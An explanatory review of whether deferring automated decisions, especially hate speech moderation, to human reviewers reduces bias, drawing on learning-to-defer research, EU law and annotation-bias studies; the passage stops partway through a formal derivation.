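# Whether deferring to human decision makers reduces algorithmic bias, and whether human judgement can be assumed fair

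## What deferral is, and three ways of assuming that the human is fair

Deferral means passing a case from an automated model to a person, who makes the final decision. Fraud teams defer suspicious purchases to analysts, and online platforms defer doubtful posts to moderators. Deferral is appealing partly because it can improve accuracy, since people can often make sense of cases that a model handles poorly. Machine-learning models can also treat groups of people unequally, and human review looks like a safeguard against this, provided that the reviewer decides more fairly than the model would have.

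A social network might use a filter that gives each post a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rules on hate speech. A post that scores 0.98 comes down automatically, and one that scores 0.03 stays up. If a user posts a sentence with a slur in it, which might be an attack on a stranger or a joke between friends, the filter might score it 0.55. The post then goes to a moderator, who reads it and decides whether to remove it.

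Large platforms have worked roughly like this for years. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes software that may remove near-certain violations automatically and queues less certain ones for reviewers. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), review teams can make the final call when a new model has low confidence, and the technology then learns from each human decision. In November 2024 Meta added that "people tend to make better decisions than technology" on nuanced and novel posts. That may well be true on average, but moderators could still make more mistakes about some groups' posts than about others'.

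There is decent evidence that sending moderators the posts a model is uncertain about uses their time efficiently. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared ways of choosing posts for moderators who can review only a limited number. Choosing the posts that the model was least sure about consistently worked better than the more common practice of choosing by toxicity score. However, they measured the combined performance of moderators and model, not equal treatment.

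### From abstention to deferral

Deferral grew out of abstention, in which a model makes no decision when its confidence is low, regardless of who decides instead. Researchers have studied abstention, also called rejection or selective classification, since C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, including a well-known 1970 paper. In a simple version, the designer sets two thresholds. Suppose a filter leaves up every post that scores below 0.2, removes every post that scores above 0.9 and abstains in between. If 900 of 1,000 posts fall outside the middle band, the filter decides 90% of cases itself, a share called its coverage. If it gets 27 of those 900 wrong, its error rate on the cases it decides, called the selective risk, is 3%.

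Widening the middle band lowers coverage and usually lowers the selective risk too. A designer can set a tolerable risk and look for the highest coverage, or set the coverage and look for the lowest risk. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) describes both versions of the problem. Neither version covers the other 100 posts, which somebody still has to decide, and the 3% doesn't measure how well those posts are decided.

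In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) start from this gap. Methods that learn when to abstain typically give the model a fixed penalty for each case it passes on. They proved that this is equivalent to assuming the decision maker does equally well on every case, which real decision makers don't. In their example, a model is bad at spotting a non-pigmented form of melanoma, and the doctor it works with is even worse. The model's low confidence is a reason to pass the case on, but the patient is better off if the model decides. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains a model to choose which cases to pass on by also considering how well the person would do on them.

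Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that learning to defer needs a human decision on every training example, whereas a fraud team might review only the hardest 5% of purchases. Deferring based on the model's confidence alone is much simpler, but it means assuming, without checking, that the human decides well.

### Handing over a case and giving advice

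It matters whether the person sees the model's recommendation. In a hand-off setting, the person decides the deferred case without seeing one. Madras and colleagues assume this setting. If the model makes a prediction, that prediction stands, and otherwise the person judges alone, perhaps with information that the model lacks. In an advice setting, the person sees the recommendation and may follow or override it, as when a judge reads a risk score before a bail hearing.

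Evidence about people who decide alone does not necessarily apply to people who decide with a model's advice, or vice versa. A moderator deciding alone relies only on their own habits, while a judge who sees a score also reacts to it. People often react badly: *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites many studies in which people relied on recommendations even when these were wrong. The cases differ too, because reviewers in a hand-off system get the hard ones, while advice often comes with every case. The model may also differ. When engineers train a classifier jointly with its deferral rule, it can specialise in the cases it keeps, and Leitão and colleagues note that this makes it useless as an adviser on the cases it hands over.

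Some designs mix deferral and advice. Under what Sargeant and colleagues call selective abstention, a loan officer sees the model's prediction only when the model is confident, so the same officer works in both settings. They compare this with "selective friction", which is always an advice setting because the officer sees every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. A design can also mix the two by accident. A moderator who knows that a filter picked out the posts in the queue already has a hint, even without seeing a score.

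### Measuring unequal treatment

To compare people with models, researchers mostly count errors by group. For the content filter, a false positive is a harmless post that is removed, and a false negative is a rule-breaking post that stays up. The figures below are invented and describe the final decisions on 1,000 reported posts from each of two groups of users.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
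| Posts that break the rules | 400 | 200 |
| Harmless posts | 600 | 800 |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 40 | 20 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Harmless posts removed | 60 | 240 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% |
| All posts removed | 420 | 420 |
| Selection rate | 42% | 42% |

The error-rate gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of a given error. Here it is zero for false negatives and 20 percentage points for false positives. Equalised odds requires both rates to be equal across groups, so these decisions fail it. Madras and colleagues average the two gaps into one number, which would be 10 points here. A single number is convenient for training a model, but it doesn't show which type of error differs between the groups.

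Equal selection rates is a different requirement: the same share of each group should receive the decision in question, in this case removal. By that measure the decisions in the table are perfectly fair, even though a harmless post from group B is three times as likely to disappear as one from group A. Repairing the false positives would break the equality. If the false positive rate for group B fell to 10%, the system would remove 80 harmless posts and 180 rule-breaking ones from that group, or 26% of the total, against 42% for group A. The conflict is general. With b for the share of a group's posts that break the rules, the selection rate is

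(1 − false negative rate) × b + false positive rate × (1 − b).

If each of the two error rates is the same for both groups but the base rate b differs, the selection rates must also differ, unless the system does no better than chance. Two studies of the same decision makers can therefore reach opposite conclusions just because one counted errors and the other counted removals.

Anyone who has the decisions can compute selection rates. Computing error rates also requires a reference standard, meaning the labels or decisions that the researcher treats as correct. For hate speech, and for much else, that standard is usually another human judgement.

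### Three assumptions

People who call a human reviewer "fair" may be assuming any of three things. The correct-labels assumption is that human labels are the correct answers. The fair-decider assumption is that the human decides deferred cases without group bias. The correction assumption is that the human notices and corrects the machine's bias. These assumptions are easy to confuse because the same moderators may label examples, decide on deferred posts and catch the filter's mistakes.

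The correct-labels assumption does the most damage when nobody notices it. Suppose a company scores its moderators against labels that the same moderators produced. Their false positive and false negative rates will be zero for every group, and equalised odds will hold, however biased they are. Leitão and colleagues therefore list labels that are independent of the human decision makers among the requirements of learning to defer, and they describe such requirements as often unfeasible. In some fields a later event can replace opinion, such as a customer reporting a fraudulent payment, but hateful posts have no such event. Even where later events exist, they can create the problem of selective labels, in which the outcome is visible only for cases that received a certain decision. If a bank declines a purchase, for example, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent.

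Correct labels do not guarantee that the human making the decisions is fair. Even if a panel of linguists debates every test post until it gets the label right, a moderator with a few seconds for each post can still take down harmless posts from group B far more often than harmless posts from group A. An even-handed moderator can also be a poor source of labels. A moderator who misreads a quarter of the harmless posts from each group, and misses rule-breaking posts equally often in both, has no gap in error rates between the groups but still mislabels many posts.

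A fair decider may also fail to correct the machine. Suppose the table records the decisions of a filter working alone, and the filter was confident in 200 of its 240 removals of harmless posts from group B and 30 of its 60 from group A. If it instead deferred every case it was unsure of to a moderator who never makes a mistake, the false positive rate would fall from 30% to 25% for group B and from 10% to 5% for group A. Both groups would benefit, but the gap would still be 20 points because the moderator would never see most of the wrongly removed posts from group B. When the machine only gives advice, someone whose unaided judgement is fair may also fail to correct it by going along with a skewed recommendation.

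A person can also correct the machine's errors and still make unfair decisions of their own. A moderator may learn that the filter wrongly flags a dialect word as an insult, and reliably override those removals. But the same moderator may be too harsh on that dialect's speakers when they write about the police, a subject on which the filter had shown no bias.

Of the three, the fair-decider assumption matters most for the decision to defer at all. Madras and colleagues noted early on that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should probably defer that group's cases less often. Sargeant and colleagues call the belief that unaided people do better on uncertain cases "frequently unwarranted", partly because of who those cases involve. Past discrimination can leave some borrowers with thin or patchy credit records, which make a model's predictions about them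 less certain, so deferral sends those borrowers disproportionately to unaided loan officers. If the officers are biased, the bias affects the people whom deferral was supposed to protect. The officers also can't know in advance who will repay. Sargeant and colleagues' lending model is hypothetical, so it shows how harm could arise, but only data on real officers could show how often it does.

Much technical work does not address the fairness of deferral. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) acknowledges the fairness motive but imposes no fairness constraint, whereas *Predict Responsibly* added a penalty for error-rate gaps to its training objective. In medical imaging, *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that existing fairness benchmarks do not cover deferral or human–AI collaboration. A hospital could therefore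 pick a model that scores well on such a benchmark without knowing whether the decisions its radiologists and the model make together are fair.

### Why the law makes this matter

European law relies on human involvement as a safeguard in two places. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many tools for recruitment and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

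This largely writes the correction assumption into law, and the European Commission has since tested that assumption in an experiment. The drafters clearly knew that overseers can be too trusting, but Article 14 has no matching provision on overseers' own prejudices.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems in service before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and public bodies have until 2 August 2030 to make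 systems intended for public authorities comply.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), already gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

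A separate proposal to amend the GDPR is still pending. An early Council draft appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European digital rights network. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

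Deferring a case to a human takes it outside Article 22. Suppose a lender's model decides nine in ten applications and defers the rest to an officer. The model's decisions are solely automated, so the lender may make them only under one of the article's exceptions. Article 22 does not apply to the officer's decisions, even if the officer is biased.

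## What hate speech annotation studies show about human bias

Hate speech is a useful test of the assumption that human labels are correct, because a filter learns nearly everything about it from annotators, the people who label examples for training or testing a model. If annotators mislabel harmless posts from one group more often than those from another, which researchers call label bias, the filter learns to do the same.

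Most of the evidence concerns annotators rather than working moderators, who apply a company's written policy and take down real posts. But the two jobs are similar, since both involve reading a stranger's post with little context and deciding whether it counts as hate speech.

### A dataset of 25,000 tweets

A dataset that appears often in this research comes from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017). The researchers started with a list of words and phrases that internet users had reported to the website Hatebase as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had posted such terms, collected those users' timelines, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a term from the list. Workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower then labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate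 speech, or neither. The researchers gave them a definition of hate speech and told them that a word alone, however offensive, did not make a tweet hateful.

At least three workers labelled each tweet, and the majority decision became its label. Tweets without a majority got no label, which left 24,802 labelled tweets. The majority called 76% of them offensive, 17% neither offensive nor hate speech, and only 5% hate speech. CrowdFlower reported an agreement score of 92%, but the workers unanimously called just 1.3% of tweets hate speech. At least one worker therefore disagreed with the label on roughly three-quarters of the tweets labelled hate speech.

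The researchers found clear mistakes in tweets that the workers and their classifier had labelled differently. Workers had labelled as hate speech an anti-racist tweet asking why nobody was boycotting the "racist" Redskins, the American football team. The researchers suspected that workers had skimmed for bad words. In a few other cases, the workers missed hate speech that the classifier identified. Workers also tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. A system that deferred to these workers would therefore sometimes have replaced a correct label with a wrong one. Others have used the dataset to simulate the human experts in deferral systems, so these errors matter beyond hate speech research.

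### Dialect and the "offensive" label

African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among, though not limited to, African Americans, and people who don't speak it often mistake its ordinary features for rudeness. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether the labels given to tweets correlated with dialect, which they estimated using a language model built from geolocated tweets and US census data. In the Davidson dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" and a slightly negative correlation with "hate speech". In a second dataset, of about 100,000 tweets each labelled by five crowd workers (Founta and colleagues, 2018), AAE had a correlation of about 0.35 with the label "abusive".

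These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. Every tweet in the Davidson dataset was included because it contains a listed term, and the list includes words that many AAE speakers use casually. The sampling may have selected the AAE tweets most likely to offend. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in their test portion of the Davidson dataset as offensive or hateful. The equivalent share for the Founta dataset was 71%.

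The 97% figure also makes the best-known number in this literature less reliable. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the Davidson labels and measured its false positives against the annotators' labels. The rate was 46.3% for AAE tweets and 9.0% for "white-aligned" tweets, whose wording the dialect model associates with white Americans. But Xia and colleagues split the data in the same way, and their test set had only 49 AAE tweets that annotators considered harmless, so the 46.3% probably represents about two dozen tweets.

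Other results from the 2019 paper are better supported. A classifier trained on the Founta labels had a false positive rate of 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for white-aligned tweets, and annotators of that dataset considered 29% of the AAE tweets harmless, rather than 3%. Sap and colleagues also ran the Davidson-trained classifier on 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, so the test did not depend on guessing dialect. The classifier labelled tweets by African American users offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white users. Reading this as bias requires assuming that the two groups post genuinely offensive tweets at similar rates, an assumption the researchers state.

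Their experiment is better evidence about people, because it kept the tweets the same and varied what the annotators knew. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing site, judged 1,351 tweets. Each condition used different workers and collected five annotations per tweet. One group saw only the tweets. A second group also saw each tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the race of the tweet's author. The researchers encouraged a third group to consider the author's likely race directly.

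Workers who saw only the tweet said that a tweet in African American English could be offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% with the dialect information and 30.1% with the prompt about race. Workers said the tweet offended them personally 26.9% of the time without extra information and 18.0% of the time with the race prompt. The dialect information made no significant difference to the average answer about personal offense.

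The obvious explanation is that workers mistook ordinary AAE for abuse and did so less once they knew the dialect. Some phrases are easy to misread this way. "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday" in AAE, yet Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from a sister company of Google, gave the AAE version a score of 95% and the other 6%. Another explanation is that workers who had just been told to think about race avoided flagging tweets because they didn't want to look prejudiced. Sap and colleagues raise this possibility, and they note that 75% of the workers who gave demographic information were white. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the tweets had no independent labels.

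The labels depended on more than the words of the tweet. A moderator who gets a deferred post with no information about its author is in the same position as the workers who answered yes 42.5% of the time.

### Five datasets, one direction

To test whether the Davidson dataset was just a bad one, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. These were the Davidson and Founta datasets, one that Waseem and Hovy labelled themselves, one that Waseem built with activists as annotators, and one from Golbeck and colleagues. They used the same dialect model as Sap and colleagues to find users whose language was strongly black-aligned or strongly white-aligned, then ran all five classifiers on those users' tweets. The table gives the share of each group's tweets that the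 classifiers put into the main negative categories.

| Training dataset | Who labelled it | Category | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Crowd workers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
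| Golbeck | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Crowd workers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The only result in the opposite direction was for racism in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, where both rates were well under 1%. It probably doesn't mean much, since a single user wrote 96% of the racist tweets in that dataset (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021, *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*).

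Vocabulary accounts for some of the gap. When Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber compared only tweets that contained the same word, most differences shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the "-a" spelling of the n-word, the Davidson-trained classifier called 58% of black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned ones hate speech, and the rate arguably should be higher for white-aligned tweets. But among tweets with the b-word, the Founta-trained classifier called 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones hate speech. Topics also matter. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that some topics in the Founta data were both disproportionately associated with AAE and disproportionately likely to count as abusive.

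This is indirect evidence about human bias, because a classifier can exaggerate a pattern in its training labels, and the way researchers picked tweets for labelling can create such a pattern. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also lacked true labels for abuse in the tweets they tested, so they could not rule out a real difference between the two groups of tweets. But a real difference would explain the results only if white-aligned users posted less abuse in nearly every category, and Davidson and his colleagues expected those users to post more hate speech, since African Americans are so often its targets.

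### What annotators believe, and who they are

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined why some annotators are harsher than others. In the first study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 hand-picked posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five were merely vulgar. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs, including items from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. In a second study, closer to how datasets are ordinarily built, 173 annotators rated 571 posts. Each post was rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators.

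Annotators who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. For the AAE posts, scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of racism and no significant relationship with ratings of offensiveness. Scores therefore account for about a third of the variation between annotators in how racist they found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. In the second study, conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist, while the link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings narrowly missed significance.

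This paper found much stronger evidence that racist annotators leave racist posts up than that they over-flag AAE. People often cite it for the second finding, which is accurate, but the effect is tiny. A moderator's racist beliefs therefore look like a serious source of false negatives on posts that attack Black people, but at most a minor source of false positives on posts that Black people write.

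The researchers had also expected white annotators to rate AAE posts as more toxic than Black annotators did, but they didn't find this. In the larger group of annotators, the difference was 0.14 standard deviations and not statistically significant, and race made no difference in the second study either. About 83 of the 641 annotators were Black, so a small effect could have gone undetected, but a large one is unlikely. The five AAE posts in the first study also contained no swearing or slurs, which gave annotators less to disagree about. Sap and colleagues suggest the result may be because attitudes to AAE vary among Black Americans and many other people now use it online.

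If Black and white annotators rate AAE about equally harshly, recruiting more Black moderators, a popular remedy, will not fix the problem unless they also know the dialect and read it charitably.

In a small pilot study in the same paper, the detector Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. If it is real, some deferral systems will work less well, because reviewers who share the detector's biases are less likely to catch its mistakes.

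### Stereotypes about the people under attack

Moderators can also be unfair to the targets of a post. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, traced stereotypes about targets from individual annotators to a finished dataset to the classifiers trained on it. They used a social psychology theory that people judge groups mainly by warmth and competence.

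For the first stage, researchers surveyed a sample of American adults balanced by age, ethnicity, gender and politics. After removing people who failed checks on their understanding of the definition of hate speech, they had 857 participants. The participants rated the warmth and competence of a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and communists, and then labelled 56 posts, seven about each group. They found slightly more hate speech against groups they thought more competent, with 3% more hate labels for each extra point on an eight-point scale. Their odds of disagreeing with other participants about those groups were also about 25% lower per point. Warmth had no significant effect.

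The second stage used the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen trained annotators had labelled the posts, with at least three annotators per post. The researchers did not have these annotators' own opinions of the groups, so they measured stereotypes in language more broadly, using a statistical model of Wikipedia text to estimate how closely each group's name was associated with words about competence or warmth. Annotators again disagreed less over posts about groups stereotyped as competent. But a majority of the trained annotators was less likely to label posts about these groups as hate speech, whereas the public had been more likely to do so.

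That reversal could mean that training made the annotators more alert to attacks on stigmatised groups. They were also mostly young, educated and liberal, which could have had the same effect. Or the difference could come from the posts, because Gab may contain more hatred of stigmatised groups, whereas the survey had the same number of posts about each group. The researchers mention all three explanations but can't choose between them.

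In the third stage, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the corpus, 100 times each. All three wrongly flagged posts as hate speech more often when the posts mentioned groups associated in language with coldness or incompetence. For one kind, each one-point increase in a group's competence score was associated with about 20% fewer false positives. False negatives showed no consistent pattern. The classifiers did not perform well. The study also counted a classification as wrong when it differed from the majority vote of the 18 annotators, so it measured errors against labels whose neutrality it questions.

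### Whether experts do better

*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) offers some support for the view that crowd workers are the problem and that platforms should defer to better annotators. Feminist and anti-racist activists and CrowdFlower workers labelled the same 6,909 tweets for racism and sexism. By majority vote, the workers labelled 5.8% of tweets racist and 19.0% sexist, compared with 1.4% and 13.1% for the activists. The activists' lower rates may surprise readers who expect activists to over-label hate speech.

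The activists agreed poorly with the workers' majority vote, with a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the workers were unanimous, kappa rose to 0.70. Waseem suggested having crowd workers do most of the labelling and experts label only the tweets on which the workers disagree, which is itself a kind of deferral. The plan is sensible, but the 0.70 is little evidence of how ordinary people would do in a deferral system, because unanimous tweets are presumably the easy ones, and the posts that a platform defers are more like the tweets that divided the workers.

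Classifiers trained on the activists' labels also scored higher than those trained on the workers' labels. However, Waseem tested each classifier against labels from the same source as its training data, so the higher scores show that the activists' labels were easier to predict but not that they were correct. The study also treated the activists as a single annotator, so it doesn't show how often they disagreed with each other.

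Annotators who apply hate speech labels less readily can still be biased. Activists labelled the Waseem dataset in the table above, and the classifier trained on it classified black-aligned tweets as sexist at about twice the rate of white-aligned ones (2.3% against 1.2%). Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber concluded that activists may be prone to similar biases as academics and crowd workers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both rates are low and Waseem drew the dataset from tweets collected by keyword, but it does mean that nobody should assume expertise in hate speech includes knowledge of AAE.

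Expert labels can also mislead when researchers use them to grade everyone else. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) had 109 crowd workers label sexist and misogynistic tweets, and found that their political leanings and sexist attitudes affected their accuracy, measured as agreement with experts. Sexist workers may well be worse judges of sexism, but if the experts mostly share one political outlook, the score partly measures whether workers share it.

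The best evidence that the right people, here native speakers, judge better than machines comes from moderating text in different languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models (language models built to flag harmful text). The test cases included contrasting kinds, such as a slur in an attack and the same slur in a statement of solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating harmful from harmless cases. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

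This supports deferral, at least to native speakers. It is a reason to send a doubtful Hindi post to someone who reads Hindi as people actually type it, rather than to whoever is next on the rota. But since AAE is a variety of English, a platform that matches moderators to posts by language alone would count any English speaker as qualified to judge posts written in AAE.

### Small effects of identity, and language models as annotators

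Several recent studies find that annotators' demographics influence their labels less than the debate might suggest. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each judged by six people as sexist or not. The annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for about 8% of the variation in labels, far less than the content of the tweets.

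In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 annotators pairs of similar comments about different groups, for example one about Catholics and one about women, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. They chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Annotators' race and gender had no significant effect on their own opinions. Age, politics and education had significant but modest effects. For example, the odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for annotators whose education ended with high school as for those with a bachelor's degree.

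Two studies suggest that annotators' identities affect their labels, but not in a simple way. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested how much of the polarisation in toxicity labels researchers can attribute to annotator groups. For religion and opinions about toxicity, the attributable part tended to grow as the groups' views diverged, while the effect of age varied between datasets. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) used 44,813 annotation records to compare white annotators with annotators of colour. It interprets the differences between them as differences in which cues in a comment go with a higher hate speech rating, and warns against treating them as fixed traits of racial groups.

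These studies measure how much annotators differ from one another, so they cannot detect a bias that all annotators share. Small demographic effects are therefore not evidence that human labels are fair. If every annotator, Black or white, misread "I saw his ass yesterday" as an insult, demographics would explain none of the variation in labels, and a model like that of Mohammadi and colleagues would attribute the whole mistake to the content of the tweet. The finding that Black and white annotators rated AAE alike is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that they rated it correctly.

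Replacing annotators with language models doesn't solve the problem. Mohammadi and colleagues told four models, including GPT-4o, to answer as a person of a given gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. These personas often failed to bring the models closer to human labels and sometimes made them worse. The models are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the method, which judges a model by its agreement with people. A model that scored perfectly would reproduce those people's biases. The group of people may also be very small. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compares human and language-model annotation of TikTok comments about immigrants, used six human annotators living in Germany, five of them white and one Asian. The paper acknowledges that annotators' politics may affect how they read anti-immigrant comments.

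### Error or legitimate difference

Researchers differ on how to handle disagreement between annotators, and some treat most of it as error. Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, discuss it largely as a product of cognitive bias, carelessness and badly designed tasks. They recommend clearer guidelines, training, calibration discussions among annotators, and a more diverse group of annotators. Most dataset builders also act as if disagreement were error. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that most merge the annotations into one label per post, 48 of them by simple majority. More than half of the datasets don't report who the annotators were, and only three mention the annotators' politics.

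Other researchers think that merging annotators' labels discards real differences of opinion. *Annotators with Attitudes* calls majority votes inadequate for toxicity and urges researchers to model the spread of opinion or the views of particular groups. Some would go further and give extra weight to the judgements of people whom a slur targets or whose dialect is in question, since they understand the language best and are the ones harmed by mistakes.

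A majority vote can produce the wrong label even when one annotator understands the post. In a hypothetical example, five annotators label the post "I saw his ass yesterday". Dana speaks African American English (AAE) and knows that the post is harmless. The other four don't speak AAE and label it "offensive" because of the word "ass". The dataset therefore records the post as offensive, and Dana's correct label counts as a mistake.

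Quality checks based on agreement can make this worse by removing the annotator who is right. Suppose the five label 100 posts, including 20 harmless posts in AAE. Dana alone labels those 20 correctly, and everyone agrees on the other 80, so she matches the majority 80% of the time. If the company drops annotators who score below 85%, a common kind of quality check, it drops Dana. The remaining four agree on every post, but their labels for all 20 AAE posts are wrong.

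Majority voting corrects most careless mistakes by individual annotators, but not mistakes that most of them share. Suppose five annotators vote on harmless posts in African American English. One of them, Dana, never misreads such a post, and the other four each misread 30% of them, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least three of the four misread the same post, which happens about 8% of the time. If the four each misread 80% of the posts instead, the majority is wrong about 82% of the time.

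The two camps are partly addressing different questions. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes datasets that aim to apply one definition, for which a single label makes sense, from datasets that aim to record the range of opinion, for which it doesn't. Whether "his ass" means "him" has a right answer, and the four annotators got it wrong. Treating such mistakes as mere differences in perspective understates how bad the labels are. Whether a platform should remove a joke between gay friends that contains a slur is partly a question of policy, and well-informed people can differ on it. If researchers treat that disagreement as noise, the group that supplied the most annotators decides the answer.

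Giving the targeted group more weight helps with misreadings if its members know the usage, but it won't necessarily produce a clear answer. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about slurs that members of their own communities have reclaimed, with 100 posts for each slur. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Telling annotators to assume that a post's author belonged to the community barely increased agreement.

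Only 21 people completed the task, all untrained and recruited through networks for AI researchers. The results could differ in a larger, more typical group. But a company looking for well-informed reviewers would naturally turn to networks like these, and these annotators hardly agreed at all. Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a community isn't enough to make someone a reliable standard for it. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that personal history was part of the reason they disagreed.

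A deferral system usually sends each case to one person. If the platform in the example assigns each deferred post to one of the five annotators at random, they will remove a harmless AAE post four times in five. An audit based on the majority labels would count those removals as correct and count only Dana's decisions to leave such posts up as errors.

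## Formal models of how deferral changes the gap between groups

The effect of deferring to human moderators on fairness depends on how often they misread each group's posts, how many of each group's cases the model passes to them, and how badly the model would have handled those cases itself. Deferring to moderators who misread one group's posts more often than another's therefore does not always make a system less fair, and deferring to even-handed moderators does not always make it fairer.

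### The learning-to-defer objective

Madras and colleagues describe the whole system in one equation. For each case, s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides the case itself, so

final decision = (1 − s) × model's decision + s × human's decision.

The training objective has the same form. It is the sum, over all the training cases, of

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × human's loss.

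A loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the right answer. Madras and colleagues use the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Suppose a post is harmless, and the filter gives this answer a probability of 60% and the moderator gives it 90%. The filter's loss is 0.51 and the moderator's is 0.11, so the total is lower if the filter defers.

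Training can change what the model predicts and which cases it defers to the human, but not how the human decides. During training, the model assigns each case a probability of deferral, which standard optimisation methods can adjust gradually. After training, it defers every case whose probability is above one half.

The fairness penalty is an extra term:

α × ½ × (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates).

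The designer chooses α, which sets how much accuracy to give up for smaller gaps in the system's final decisions, including the human's. Anything that shrinks the gap lowers the penalty. If the moderator is harsh on group B, training can therefore lower the penalty by deferring fewer of group B's posts, but also by making the filter worse for group A.

### Why abstention assumes an evenly reliable human

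In ordinary abstention, a fixed penalty c takes the place of the human's loss:

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × c.

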